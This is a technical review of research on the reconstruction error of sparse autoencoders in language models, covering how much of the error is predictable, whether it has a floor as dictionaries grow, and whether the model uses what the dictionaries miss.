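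Descriptions in ordinary language don't have to be sums of directions, but testing them would still not settle whether part of the computation has no human description. In Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, one copy of Claude describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the text. The remaining error could be large because the copies learned the task badly. It could also be small even if the text doesn't explain what the model is doing. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which describes a similar experiment on the open model Qwen3-8B, warns that this kind of training favours any text that helps reconstruct the activation, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

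## What the error contains and whether larger dictionaries remove it

Choosing between the four views requires examining the error itself. In "Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders", Engels and colleagues measured how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict. They found that much of it is predictable, and that the rest hardly shrinks as dictionaries grow.

### Predicting the error from the activation

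The team studied three open models using public autoencoders: Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their formulas on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

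Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the reconstruction error. The team fitted three regressions:

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 \approx a \cdot x, \qquad e \approx Bx, \qquad \lVert e_{\text{large}} \rVert^2 \approx c\,\lVert e_{\text{small}} \rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is a vector, $B$ is a matrix and $c$ is a single number. The score for each is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the formula accounts for.

The left-hand regression predicts only the size of the error. Its $R^2$ was between 0.70 and 0.95, with lower scores in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token, the length of the activation and the number of active latents, did much worse except in the first few layers.

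The middle regression predicts the whole error vector, which is harder. Its $R^2$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for dictionaries that were wider or had more active latents. The team measured a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the predicted error and the activation. If the matrix were only undoing shrinkage, the two would point in the same direction and the similarity would be close to 1.

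The right-hand regression compares two dictionaries of different widths on the same tokens. Because $c$ is a single number, the formula can work only if the larger dictionary has the same pattern of easy and hard tokens as the smaller one. The formula worked well for all the pairs tested at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, though less well as the difference in width grew.

Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the linear error and the rest, $e - Bx$, the nonlinear error. "Nonlinear" means only that the linear map $B$ did not predict that part.

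### Missing features, a dense component and introduced error

To explain these results, the team assumed that some of a model's features have their own directions, as in Smith's weak feature hypothesis, and that the rest of the activation is a dense component $D(x)$. The dense component could be noise, a nonlinear code, or anything else that a short sum of directions can't capture. A dictionary with $m$ latents learns the $m$ most common features, but gets their strengths and directions slightly wrong. The error then has three parts:

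$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} a_i w_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense component}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} (a_i w_i - z_i d_i)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

As before, $a_i$ and $w_i$ are the true strength and direction of a feature, and $z_i$ and $d_i$ are the strength and direction of the matching latent.

An absent feature can produce a linearly predictable error. Suppose an activation is $a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2$, with $w_1$ and $w_2$ perpendicular, and the dictionary contains only $w_1$. The error is $a_2 w_2$, which a matrix that projects the activation onto $w_2$ reproduces exactly. Introduced error is usually harder to predict. A latent with a threshold of 0.3 loses a feature of strength 0.2 completely but copies one of strength 3 without loss, and no linear map can do both.

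The squared length of the error is a less obvious case, because squaring is not linear. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular features, and each feature $i$ has strength $s_i$ when present and 0 otherwise. Its strength $a_i$ then satisfies $a_i^2 = s_i a_i$, since both sides are either 0 or $s_i^2$. So

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 = \sum_i s_i a_i = \Big(\sum_i s_i w_i\Big) \cdot e$$

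and a single vector predicts the squared length perfectly. For example, if two features have strengths 3 and 1, the vector $(3, 1)$ gives 9 when only the stronger feature is present and 10 when both are. By contrast, noise that is symmetric around zero fails this test on its own, because $e$ and $-e$ have the same length but any linear formula gives them opposite predictions.

The prediction is less accurate if a feature's strength varies, or if the directions overlap and the features are often active together. For example, when strengths follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1 (taking values 0, 1, 2 and so on), the correlation between the predicted and true squared lengths is $3/\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.90. (The paper gives 0.73, which looks like an arithmetic slip.) The team checked the argument on reconstructions, which are sums of known latents. The vector that best predicted their squared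 length was close to the sum of the latents' directions, weighted by each latent's average strength, as the argument implies.

In this account, the errors of large dictionaries are harder to predict because fewer features are missing, so the dense component and the introduced error make up a larger share of the total error. Large dictionaries fail on the same tokens as small ones because those two parts hardly change with width.

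### Checking the method with artificial noise

If the account is right, the regressions can also be used to estimate the parts of the error. The nonlinear error would estimate the introduced error. Subtracting the nonlinear error from the total error that remains with an infinitely wide dictionary would estimate the dense component.

To test these estimates, the team needed activations whose contents they knew. They used the output of a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, which is a sparse sum of known directions, and passed it through the same autoencoder again as a new activation. They disabled some of the latents to simulate absent features, added Gaussian noise to the new activation to simulate a dense component, and added noise to the second output to simulate introduced error.

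The estimates mostly tracked the right kind of noise:

| Noise added to | Correlation with the dense estimate | Correlation with the introduced estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The activation | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| The autoencoder's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

So the method can separate the two kinds of noise when the features resemble the latents of an existing autoencoder, but this does not show whether real missing features resemble those latents.

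### The fitted floor

The team then compared dictionaries of different widths at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active latents per token. As Shi and colleagues report, the best fit for a dictionary with $n$ latents was

$$\text{FVU}(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

| Latents | Total FVU | Part that shrinks with width | Constant as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.125 | 60% |
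| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.065 | 74% |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 0.034 | 85% |
| 1 billion | 0.19 | 0.004 | 98% |

Halving the part of the FVU that shrinks takes about nine times as many latents. According to the formula, going from a million to a billion latents would lower the FVU by only 3 percentage points. Like the constant that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, the floor of 0.186 is extrapolated from a fitted curve, in this case for one layer of one model.

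The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across the range of widths, both on average and on individual tokens, and nearly all the improvement was in the linear error. In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal, so the nonlinear error was about 0.155. Combined with the floor, this gives a rough breakdown of that dictionary's error: 40% absent features (0.125), 50% introduced error (0.155) and 10% dense component (0.03). The figure for the dense component is the least certain because it is a small difference between two larger estimates.

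If this breakdown is right, it gives some support to three of the four views, but most of the error floor comes from the method. Undiscovered features account for much of the error when the dictionary is small, but little of it when the dictionary is very large.

The floor also depends on how many latents may be active, since the nonlinear error fell as that number rose. The 0.186 figure is therefore an estimate for descriptions with about 60 active latents, not for sparse autoencoders in general.

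### Attempts to remove the nonlinear error

The nonlinear error also differed modestly from the linear error in other tests, as we would expect if the two are different in kind. Across 329 dictionaries, the squared length of the nonlinear error was clearly harder to predict from the activation. The new autoencoders from the previous section also did slightly worse on the nonlinear error, leaving 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. Both kinds of error harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

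The gap between 59% and 54% is smaller than one would expect if the linear error were mostly missing features and the nonlinear error contained none. A sparse dictionary reconstructed 41% of the nonlinear error, so that error must have considerable structure. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the linear error is a linear transformation of the activation and may inherit the activation's structure.

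The team tried to remove the nonlinear error more directly. They kept the dictionaries' directions but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that builds the description of each activation one latent at a time. Each time, it picks the latent that best matches the remaining error and readjusts the strengths. With the same number of active latents, this lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

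This result fits poorly with the team's account, because if the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error, an encoder that chooses latents and strengths more accurately ought to reduce it. The team suggests that pursuit mainly fixed easy linear errors such as shrinkage. If an autoencoder makes every strength 10% too small, for example, a linear map can predict the error. The remaining introduced error would then have to come from faulty directions or from the limit on active latents, neither of which pursuit changes. Alternatively, much of the nonlinear error may not be introduced error.

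Information from elsewhere in the model helped more. In Gemma 2, the activation at layer 20 is the sum of the activation at layer 19 and the outputs of layer 20's own attention and MLP sublayers. An autoencoder for one of these components might capture something that the autoencoder for the sum misses. The team could use reconstructions of the components to predict 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error, which is useful for tracing computations but leaves most of the error unexplained.

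They could also predict 50% of the nonlinear error from the layer-20 reconstruction, but this figure means little. The error is by definition the activation minus the reconstruction, so someone who has both can calculate it exactly. The team acknowledges that this may make the figure misleading.

Engels and colleagues also suggested giving autoencoders a small extra channel for dense information, which would not count towards the limit on active latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the simplest version, a channel for a single direction. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values on certain tokens, so one direction can hold most of the variance. Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training the autoencoder and added it back to the output afterwards.

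On the tokens with enormous values, ordinary autoencoders for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents to represent this one direction. The extra channel freed those latents for other uses. It cut the error outside the dominant direction by 34% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested. Channels with more directions might reduce the error further.

### Why a predictable error need not consist of features

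Engels and colleagues argue that the error is predictable because much of it consists of features the dictionary has not learned. They use a model to show that missing features would make the error predictable, but other things can also make it predictable.

The squared length of the error can be predictable even if the error contains no features. Suppose the error is pure noise, with an average squared length of 1 on ordinary prose and 4 on computer code. Suppose also that the text is half prose and half code, and that the model has a direction for code. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 entries, and the squared length of evenly spread Gaussian noise with that many entries typically varies by only about 2% around its average. A formula that uses the code direction would therefore predict the squared length of the error with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

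The error vector can also be predictable without containing any features. If noise occupies directions that the learned features don't use, a linear map can recover it perfectly from the activation. Shi and colleagues argue more generally that the predictable structure the regression finds is not necessarily a set of interpretable features.

There is better evidence that the linear error contains missing features. It shrinks as dictionaries gain latents, which is expected if some of the new latents represent features that were missing. Results from the medical autoencoders in *Resurrecting the Salmon* also support this, since both the size and the direction of their errors were harder to predict than those of Gemma Scope's errors.

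The claim that a linear map can predict about half of the error is based on an average $R^2$, which can differ from the share of total variance explained. The team calculated $R^2$ separately for each entry of the error vector and averaged the results, so an entry with little variance counts as much as one with a lot. For example, if an error has two entries with variances of 100 and 1, and the map explains 20% of the first and 80% of the second, the average $R^2$ is 0.5, but the map explains only about 21% of the total variance.

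Total variance has the opposite problem, because a few directions can dominate it. In one of Delisle and Tan's tests, a dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. This problem probably had little effect on the central study, because in the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside the dominant direction is typically only 2–5% higher than the overall FVU.

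### Missing features that look nonlinear

Missing features can also end up in the nonlinear error, which is a more serious problem. The example with two perpendicular features works because the missing feature has a direction to itself. In superposition, missing features overlap with learned ones, and a linear map can't fully separate them.

The team came across this problem in a test with random vectors. They built artificial activations in 4,000 dimensions from 100,000 random directions, with about 100 active at a time, and simulated the autoencoder by leaving out some of the directions. They added no noise or other error, so the nonlinear error should have been zero however many directions they left out. Instead, it rose and then fell in a parabola as they left out more.

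A short calculation explains the shape. Let the missing features hold a share $q$ of the variance, and suppose that the missing and learned features are independent and both spread evenly over all directions. The best linear guess at the missing part is then $qx$, and the share of the activation's variance that remains unexplained is

$$(1-q)^2 q + q^2 (1-q) = q(1-q)$$

The part of the error that a linear map from the activation cannot predict is zero when the dictionary is missing no features, because there is no error. It is also zero when the dictionary is missing every feature, because the error is then the activation itself. In between, it is above zero because the linear map cannot fully separate missing features from learned ones.

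The dictionary with 16,384 latents has a total error of $q = 0.31$, for which the formula gives a nonlinear error of 0.21. An error made entirely of missing features could therefore look more than two thirds nonlinear. The dictionary's actual error was about half nonlinear, so the size of the nonlinear error is poor evidence that the autoencoder introduced it.

Engels and colleagues reply that random vectors are a poor substitute for real features. They cite other work in which artificial activations behaved realistically only when their directions overlapped in the same way as an autoencoder's latents. Their objection is fair, because real features are not arranged at random. But their successful check used only directions that an autoencoder had already learned, and the features it has failed to learn may be less well separated.

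If the nonlinear error consisted of missing features spread evenly over all directions, it should fall from 0.21 to 0.17 as larger dictionaries reduce the total error from 0.31 to 0.22. The team saw no clear fall at the two layers with the most dictionaries. The nonlinear error fell somewhat at four other layers, but these had too few dictionaries to be sure. Missing features probably account for some of the nonlinear error, but they don't easily explain all of it.

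### Whether other layers have a floor

A floor at one layer could be peculiar to that layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general pattern in 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B combined.

At most layers they could not tell whether there was a floor, because only two dictionary widths were available, and two points are too few to fit a curve with a floor. Suppose we knew only that the FVU was 0.31 at 16,384 latents and 0.25 at 131,072. The fitted curve above passes through both points and levels off at 0.186. A power law with no floor, $0.25\,(n/131{,}072)^{-0.104}$, also passes through both but falls to about 0.10 at a billion latents. At a million latents the curves give 0.22 and 0.20, so even a third width would separate them only slightly.

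Zaher and colleagues therefore estimated a floor only at six layers with three or more widths. At the other layers, they measured how fast the error fell between the available widths and compared this rate with four measures of the shape of the layer's set of activations. These included intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways in which nearby activations vary) and curvature (how far the set bends away from a flat surface). The four measures predicted the rate better than the layer's depth did, including at layers left out of the fit.

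In a language model, intrinsic dimension and curvature change together from layer to layer, so their effects are hard to separate. The team varied them independently in 150 artificial surfaces. Intrinsic dimension determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary got wider, and curvature determined how much error remained in the widest dictionary. The remaining error at the six layers of Gemma followed the same pattern.

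This supports the view that much of the error is structure whose shape the autoencoder fits poorly. But Shi and colleagues note that a curved feature need not leave a lasting error, and with one active latent, the error on a circle falls toward zero as $1/n^2$. The remaining error on the artificial surfaces was measured at the largest width the team trained. The "wall" in the paper's title may therefore be error that keeps falling as width increases, but too slowly to be eliminated at practical widths.

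### When new latents go to old features

A dictionary's error can fall without the dictionary finding new features. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) worked out that an ideal dictionary trained with an L1 penalty keeps splitting the data into finer categories as its width grows without limit. Eventually every ray, or direction in which some activation points, has its own latent, and the only error left is shrinkage. But two activations from a language model almost never point in exactly the same direction, so the dictionary would amount to a list of the training data.

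Michaud and colleagues studied a less extreme version of this problem at realistic widths. In their model, a wider dictionary always represents more features if the features are discrete. But extra latents can keep improving the reconstruction of a feature manifold, such as a circle of dates, so a dictionary might lower its loss more by adding latents to a common manifold than by representing a rare feature for the first time.

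To see when this happens, take the earlier power law for how often features occur, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and suppose that giving $n_i$ latents to feature $i$ reduces its loss to $n_i^{-\beta}$. A large $\beta$ means that a few latents are enough, while a small one means that the loss keeps falling slowly as latents are added. The best dictionary with $N$ latents minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

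At the optimum, one more latent must be equally useful wherever it goes, which means that $p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is the same for every feature with latents. The number of latents per feature is then

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as it does with discrete features. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, latents pile up on the most common features, so the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features.

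One manifold can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold, all the others were discrete, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary with 100 million latents represented just 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold.

Comparing the two gains shows why. With $n$ latents already on the manifold, adding another lowers the loss by about $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, in units of the manifold's frequency. A latent for the $i$th feature lowers it by $i^{-1.5}$. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and $n$ is 97 million, the two gains are equal when $i$ is about 2.9 million. Beyond that point, adding a latent to the manifold lowers the loss more than adding one for another feature.

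In this situation the explanations of the error overlap. The missing features are ordinary ones with their own directions, but they are missing because the dictionary used its latents to represent something that does not fit a single direction. The error would also be easy to mistake for one that larger dictionaries cannot reduce, since a loss that falls as $N^{-0.05}$ drops by only 3% when the width $N$ doubles.

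### Whether real dictionaries do this

The value of $\beta$ depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on points from the surfaces of spheres of different dimensions. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, $\beta$ was about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents, and the loss was still falling at the end of that range. If the manifolds in language models were like these spheres, most plausible values of $\alpha$ would put dictionaries in the bad regime.

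But all the points on such a surface have the same length, while real features vary in intensity. When the team let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss for both ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This is the compact solution in which four atoms reconstruct a circle exactly. The circles found in language models do vary in radius, so autoencoders may not waste many latents on manifolds in practice. Michaud and colleagues call this probably the strongest argument against expecting the problem.

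The likely reason is that an encoder with a fixed threshold can't pick out a narrow range of directions when points vary in length. To cover a small arc of a circle, a latent must be active only for points near its direction. If every point has length 1, a threshold of 0.97 restricts the latent to points within about 14 degrees of that direction. But a point of length 2 passes the same threshold up to 61 degrees away, and a point of length 0.5 never passes it.

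This reassurance may not apply to TopK autoencoders, which keep the largest latents instead of comparing each one with a fixed threshold. Doubling the length of an activation roughly doubles every latent's value, so their order stays the same. A TopK encoder could therefore still split a curve into narrow pieces. Michaud and colleagues did not report that case.

The team looked for signs of splitting in real dictionaries. If thousands of latents lie on one low-dimensional curve, many of them must have a neighbour with almost the same direction. Few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had such a neighbour, though some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary the team examined closely, each of these neighbours was dead, and many of the live latents were for single digits or letters. The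 team speculates that the autoencoder had begun to split a manifold during training and then dropped the duplicates.

This check works well for finding crowded circles but less well for crowded surfaces with more dimensions. If 10,000 directions are scattered at random over a sphere in eight dimensions, each one's nearest neighbour is typically about 20 degrees away, a cosine similarity of only 0.94. A dictionary could therefore place thousands of latents on such a sphere with few near-duplicates.

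In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested real dictionaries on manifolds they had already identified. They trained five types of autoencoder, including TopK and JumpReLU, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and collected activations for concepts such as days, years, colours and temperatures. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance, and counted how many they needed.

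The explained variance kept rising as more latents were included, well past the number of dimensions that each manifold occupied, so the dictionaries had not found the compact solution, in which a few latents per concept are enough. The latents overlapped and were partly redundant, which the team calls dilution. For calendar years, most of the dictionaries had some latents that responded to the final digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

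So the compact solution seen in toy examples does not carry over fully to language models, and real dictionaries use more latents than they need to represent manifolds. But in the bad regime, this excess would have to keep growing as dictionaries get wider, until it accounted for most of the new latents, and Bhalla and colleagues did not test for that. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries are in the bad regime, because nobody knows how common the true features are or what shapes most manifolds have.

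## Whether the model uses what the dictionary leaves out

We can't tell whether the model uses the error from its size or from how it changes with dictionary width. If the error is noise that later layers ignore, deleting it would hardly change the model's predictions. A large change would count against this version of the noise view only if it came from losing something the model uses, because any deletion of the same size might change the predictions as much.

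### Reconstructions compared with random vectors

To delete the error, researchers put the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of the activation $x$ and let the rest of the model run. They usually measure the change in predictions by the KL divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ before the replacement and $Q(t)$ the probability after it. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the model first gave two tokens 50% each and then gave them 80% and 20%, it is 0.22.

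In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared each reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. On 2 million tokens, reconstructions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer. They also raised the cross-entropy loss two to four times as much. For autoencoders trained on the output of attention sublayers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

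Shrinkage did not explain the gap. The build-up of similar errors across neighbouring tokens did not explain it either, because reconstructions still did more than twice as much damage as random vectors when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. The gap varied a lot, with many reconstructions no worse than a typical random vector and others far worse. It was unrelated to how common the token was, which is slight evidence against the view that the error consists mainly of features for rare words.

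However, a random vector is a weak comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers presumably respond most to the directions that vary. Suppose that the rest of GPT-2 Small responds equally to 100 of the 768 perpendicular directions and not at all to the others. A random vector has about 13% of its squared length in those 100. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the part the model responds to, so a vector of the same length lying entirely within the 100 directions would cause 7.7 times as much divergence. Errors with 29% to 59% of their squared length there would reproduce Gurnee's whole range, even if they were pure noise.

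### Random vectors that resemble activations

A fairer comparison needs random changes in directions along which activations vary. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) moved each activation towards either a real activation from different text or an artificial one with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Moving towards real activations changed the model's predictions more than moving towards artificial ones, which suggested that the model was especially sensitive to real features.

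This comparison had a flaw. The direction from $x$ to another activation $y$ is $y - x$, so every step along it also subtracts some of $x$ and weakens all the features active on the token. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed the problem by using the difference between two other activations, neither of them the original. That gives three baselines, which test different things:

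| Direction of the random change | What it shares with real activations | What a larger effect from the error would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Any direction, all equally likely | Nothing | The error lies in directions the model responds to |
| Difference between two artificial activations | How much they vary in each direction | The error contains something beyond noise of the right shape |
| Difference between two real activations | Under the linear representation hypothesis, the features themselves | The error does more damage than a mixture of real features |

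Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that reconstructions do much more damage than changes in arbitrary directions. At layer 6, however, reconstructions did about as much damage as changes along the difference between two artificial activations. At other layers, the new baselines were generally closer to the reconstructions than the arbitrary-direction baseline was, but the remaining gap varied in size. Engels and colleagues summarize this by saying that the effect disappears, which is fair for layer 6 but too strong for the model as a whole.

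The reply removes the puzzle about why the errors were so harmful, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. At layer 6, removing the error does about as much harm as adding a mixture of real features of the same size. But artificial noise also does about as much harm, so the comparison doesn't show that the error contains features. Once Lee and Heimersheim stopped subtracting the original activation, the difference between real and artificial directions was minimal, and Heimersheim has since said that the earlier result on sensitive directions may largely be an effect of the baseline.

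The dictionary's own latents don't reliably stand out on this test either. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the directions of latents that were inactive in the text, the effect was larger or smaller than the artificial baseline's, depending on the type of autoencoder and its L0. If a dictionary's learned directions can look like shaped noise, the test cannot establish that the error is only noise.

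### Giving back part of the error

Engels and colleagues asked whether the linear or the nonlinear error does the damage. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they inserted the reconstruction plus one of the two parts and measured how much of the lost performance came back:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L(\hat{x}) - L(\hat{x} + \text{part})}{L(\hat{x}) - L(x)}$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss with the given vector in place. Adding both parts would restore the activation exactly and score 100%.

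Each part recovered roughly the share that its size would predict, though the linear error perhaps recovered slightly more. Both parts therefore affect the model, which is evidence against the idea that the nonlinear error is just noise that later layers filter out.

Measuring how much the loss improves when each part of the error is added back is less informative about what the parts contain. If the linear error consists of missing features, adding it back restores information the model needs. If the nonlinear error is mostly error that the autoencoder introduced, adding it back corrects that error, though the model never used that vector as a separate source of information. The loss would improve in both cases. The GPT-2 experiments also suggest that the model is about equally sensitive to any change that resembles a difference between activations. If so, we should expect each part to do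 damage in proportion to its size, whatever it contains.

The damage also depends on the layer. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) replaced activations with reconstructions in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, and used the results to calculate an upper bound on each original model's loss. The paper counts a bound as informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. All three models passed, but the test is weak, because a reconstruction can lose a great deal and still beat uniform guessing.

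In Llama 3 8B, reconstructions at later layers preserved the model's predictions better, partly because they were more accurate and partly because the rest of the model amplified the remaining error less. In GPT-2 Small, the layer made much less difference. An error of a given size can therefore affect predictions more at one layer than at another, and this pattern may differ between models. None of the three models studied is newer than 2024.

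### Errors in a grammar task

Average loss on general text can hide what the error does in a particular computation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) studied how Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B choose between singular and plural verbs. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural.

They drew the computation as a diagram of latents and error nodes. To estimate a node's importance, they took a pair of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and calculated how far the model's preference would shift if the node took its value from the other sentence. They then kept the most important nodes as the circuit $C$, overwrote everything else with averages, and scored the result by its faithfulness:

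$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average preference for one verb form over the other, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node overwritten. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma were enough to recover most of the performance. But these counts included error nodes, each of which is an entire vector counted as one node. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors, performance fell severely, and adding more latents to the circuit could not restore it to its previous maximum. Removing the MLP and attention errors reduced performance less.

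This is not surprising, since a residual-stream dictionary has to reconstruct the sum of all earlier components' outputs. The damage can also build up, because the team removed what the dictionaries missed at many layers at once. If each of 17 layers weakened the signal for the subject's number by 5%, only 42% of it would be left. A severe loss in this test could therefore come from a small error at each layer.

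Marks and colleagues also ran the opposite test, leaving all the errors in place and removing latents from the circuit. Removing only a few latents eliminated the model's performance on the task. So the model needs the latents as well as the errors, which don't contain a complete backup copy of the computation.

### Restoring the latents that the errors affect

A project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, looked more closely at the errors in the Gemma 2 2B circuit. The team began by checking the faithfulness score and found that its average could mislead. When the model has almost no preference between the verb forms, the denominator is close to zero and the score can take extreme values. The team therefore kept only the 16,433 prompts, out of 50,538, on which the model clearly preferred the right verb. A circuit with about 1,000 nodes had averaged 0.83 on all the prompts, but it averaged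 0.53 on these. It worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest. (The team selected nodes by a cheaper approximation than Marks and colleagues did, so this does not directly correct the original figures.)

The team suspected that the errors contain partly built features. In the circuit diagram, errors at successive layers feed into one another until layer 18, where a latent for plural subjects appears. The model may build this feature over several layers, and the dictionaries may capture it only once it is complete.

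To test the idea, the team replaced the residual-stream errors on the last token with their averages at every layer except the last two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored selected latents to their values in the intact model, keeping the errors overwritten. If the errors mattered only because they helped compute the plural-subject latent, restoring that latent alone should have fully reversed the drop.

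It did not, but restoring the top 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to roughly 0.8. Much of the errors' effect on this task therefore passes through latents in later dictionaries. This is mildly encouraging for interpretability because it means the errors are not part of a wholly separate computation that stays hidden all the way to the output.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what the errors contain. Latents in layers 18 and 19 are close to the answer, so restoring them would probably repair the damage from many other deletions in earlier layers. The result would look much the same if the errors contained ordinary missing features that influence those latents. The team had hoped to test their idea further with crosscoders, dictionaries shared across several layers, but too many of their latents died in training.

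The errors in the middle layers had the strongest joint effect. Overwriting them in layers 11 to 18 alone lowered faithfulness to 0.3. Over stretches of eight layers, overwriting errors did more harm than overwriting latents, even when the latents' total estimated importance was higher. These comparisons are rough, because other parts of a model can compensate for a deletion.

### Whether the error only keeps activations in their normal range

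One reader of the project suggested a more mundane explanation. Later layers were trained on real activations, and a reconstruction without its error may be unlike anything they normally receive. Removing the error could then make them fail even if it contains no information about the sentence for them to use.

Experiments on GPT-2 give some support for this. Heimersheim and Mendel found that real activations sit on plateaus, where small random changes affect the output less than the same changes to an artificial activation. In their example, rotating the activation barely changed the predictions until the angle reached about 40 degrees. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an attempt to build realistic activations by adding up latents. Imitating the statistics and geometry of real latents made the synthetic activations more realistic, but they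 still lacked plateaus. Reconstructions are also sums of latents, so they might fall outside the region where small changes have little effect on the output, though reconstructions of real activations should be closer to that region than artificial mixtures are.

The best evidence against the normal-range explanation comes from exchanging errors instead of overwriting them. When the AI Safety Camp team took the error from a sentence with a plural subject and put it into the matching singular sentence, the model shifted towards the plural verb. Both errors come from real text of the same kind, so if they only kept activations in their normal range, exchanging them should not favour either verb. The reader agreed that this made the explanation much weaker, but thought both effects could be present.

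So some of the errors contain information about the subject's number, and the model uses it. This information may come from a feature the autoencoder missed or from a known feature it reconstructed badly, and exchanging errors between sentences can't distinguish the two. If shrinkage makes the latent for plural subjects too weak, for example, the missing strength stays in the error and moves with it to the other sentence. Some leakage of this kind is likely, because Gemma Scope's reconstructed vectors are slightly too short.

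The team also compared replacing errors with their average and setting them to zero. Zeroing errors did more harm over short stretches of layers, but for latents the choice made little difference. The average error is the same for every sentence, so it carries no information about whether a particular subject is plural. It might contain information common to all the sentences in the task, as the team suggests, or be an offset that later layers are adapted to. In the restoration experiment, however, the model did better with zeros than with averages, reaching a faithfulness of 1.0 when the team restored 100 latents in layers 16 to 19. The team found this hard to explain, and it is also hard to explain with the normal-range account.

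It would be useful to repeat the restoration experiment with the linear and nonlinear errors separated. The result would favor the normal-range explanation if only the nonlinear error mattered, and would make missing features more likely if the linear error mattered.

The team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the error. The probes用 statements such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Ukraine", which vary in who is speaking and whether the statement is true, and learned to detect such properties and combinations of them. At first, probes on the error were more accurate than probes on the full activation. This would have been odd, because the full activation contains the error as well as whatever the autoencoder captured.

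The advantage came from the training method. The error is about half as long as the activation, and the optimizer's default settings seem to have suited shorter vectors. With ordinary regularized logistic regression, all the probes improved, and the one trained on the full activation did best. Pushing the model along a truth direction found in the error also changed its answers less than pushing it along one found in the full activation. The error contains readable information about these statements, but there is no sign that it holds information missing from everywhere else.

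### Large components that hardly affect predictions

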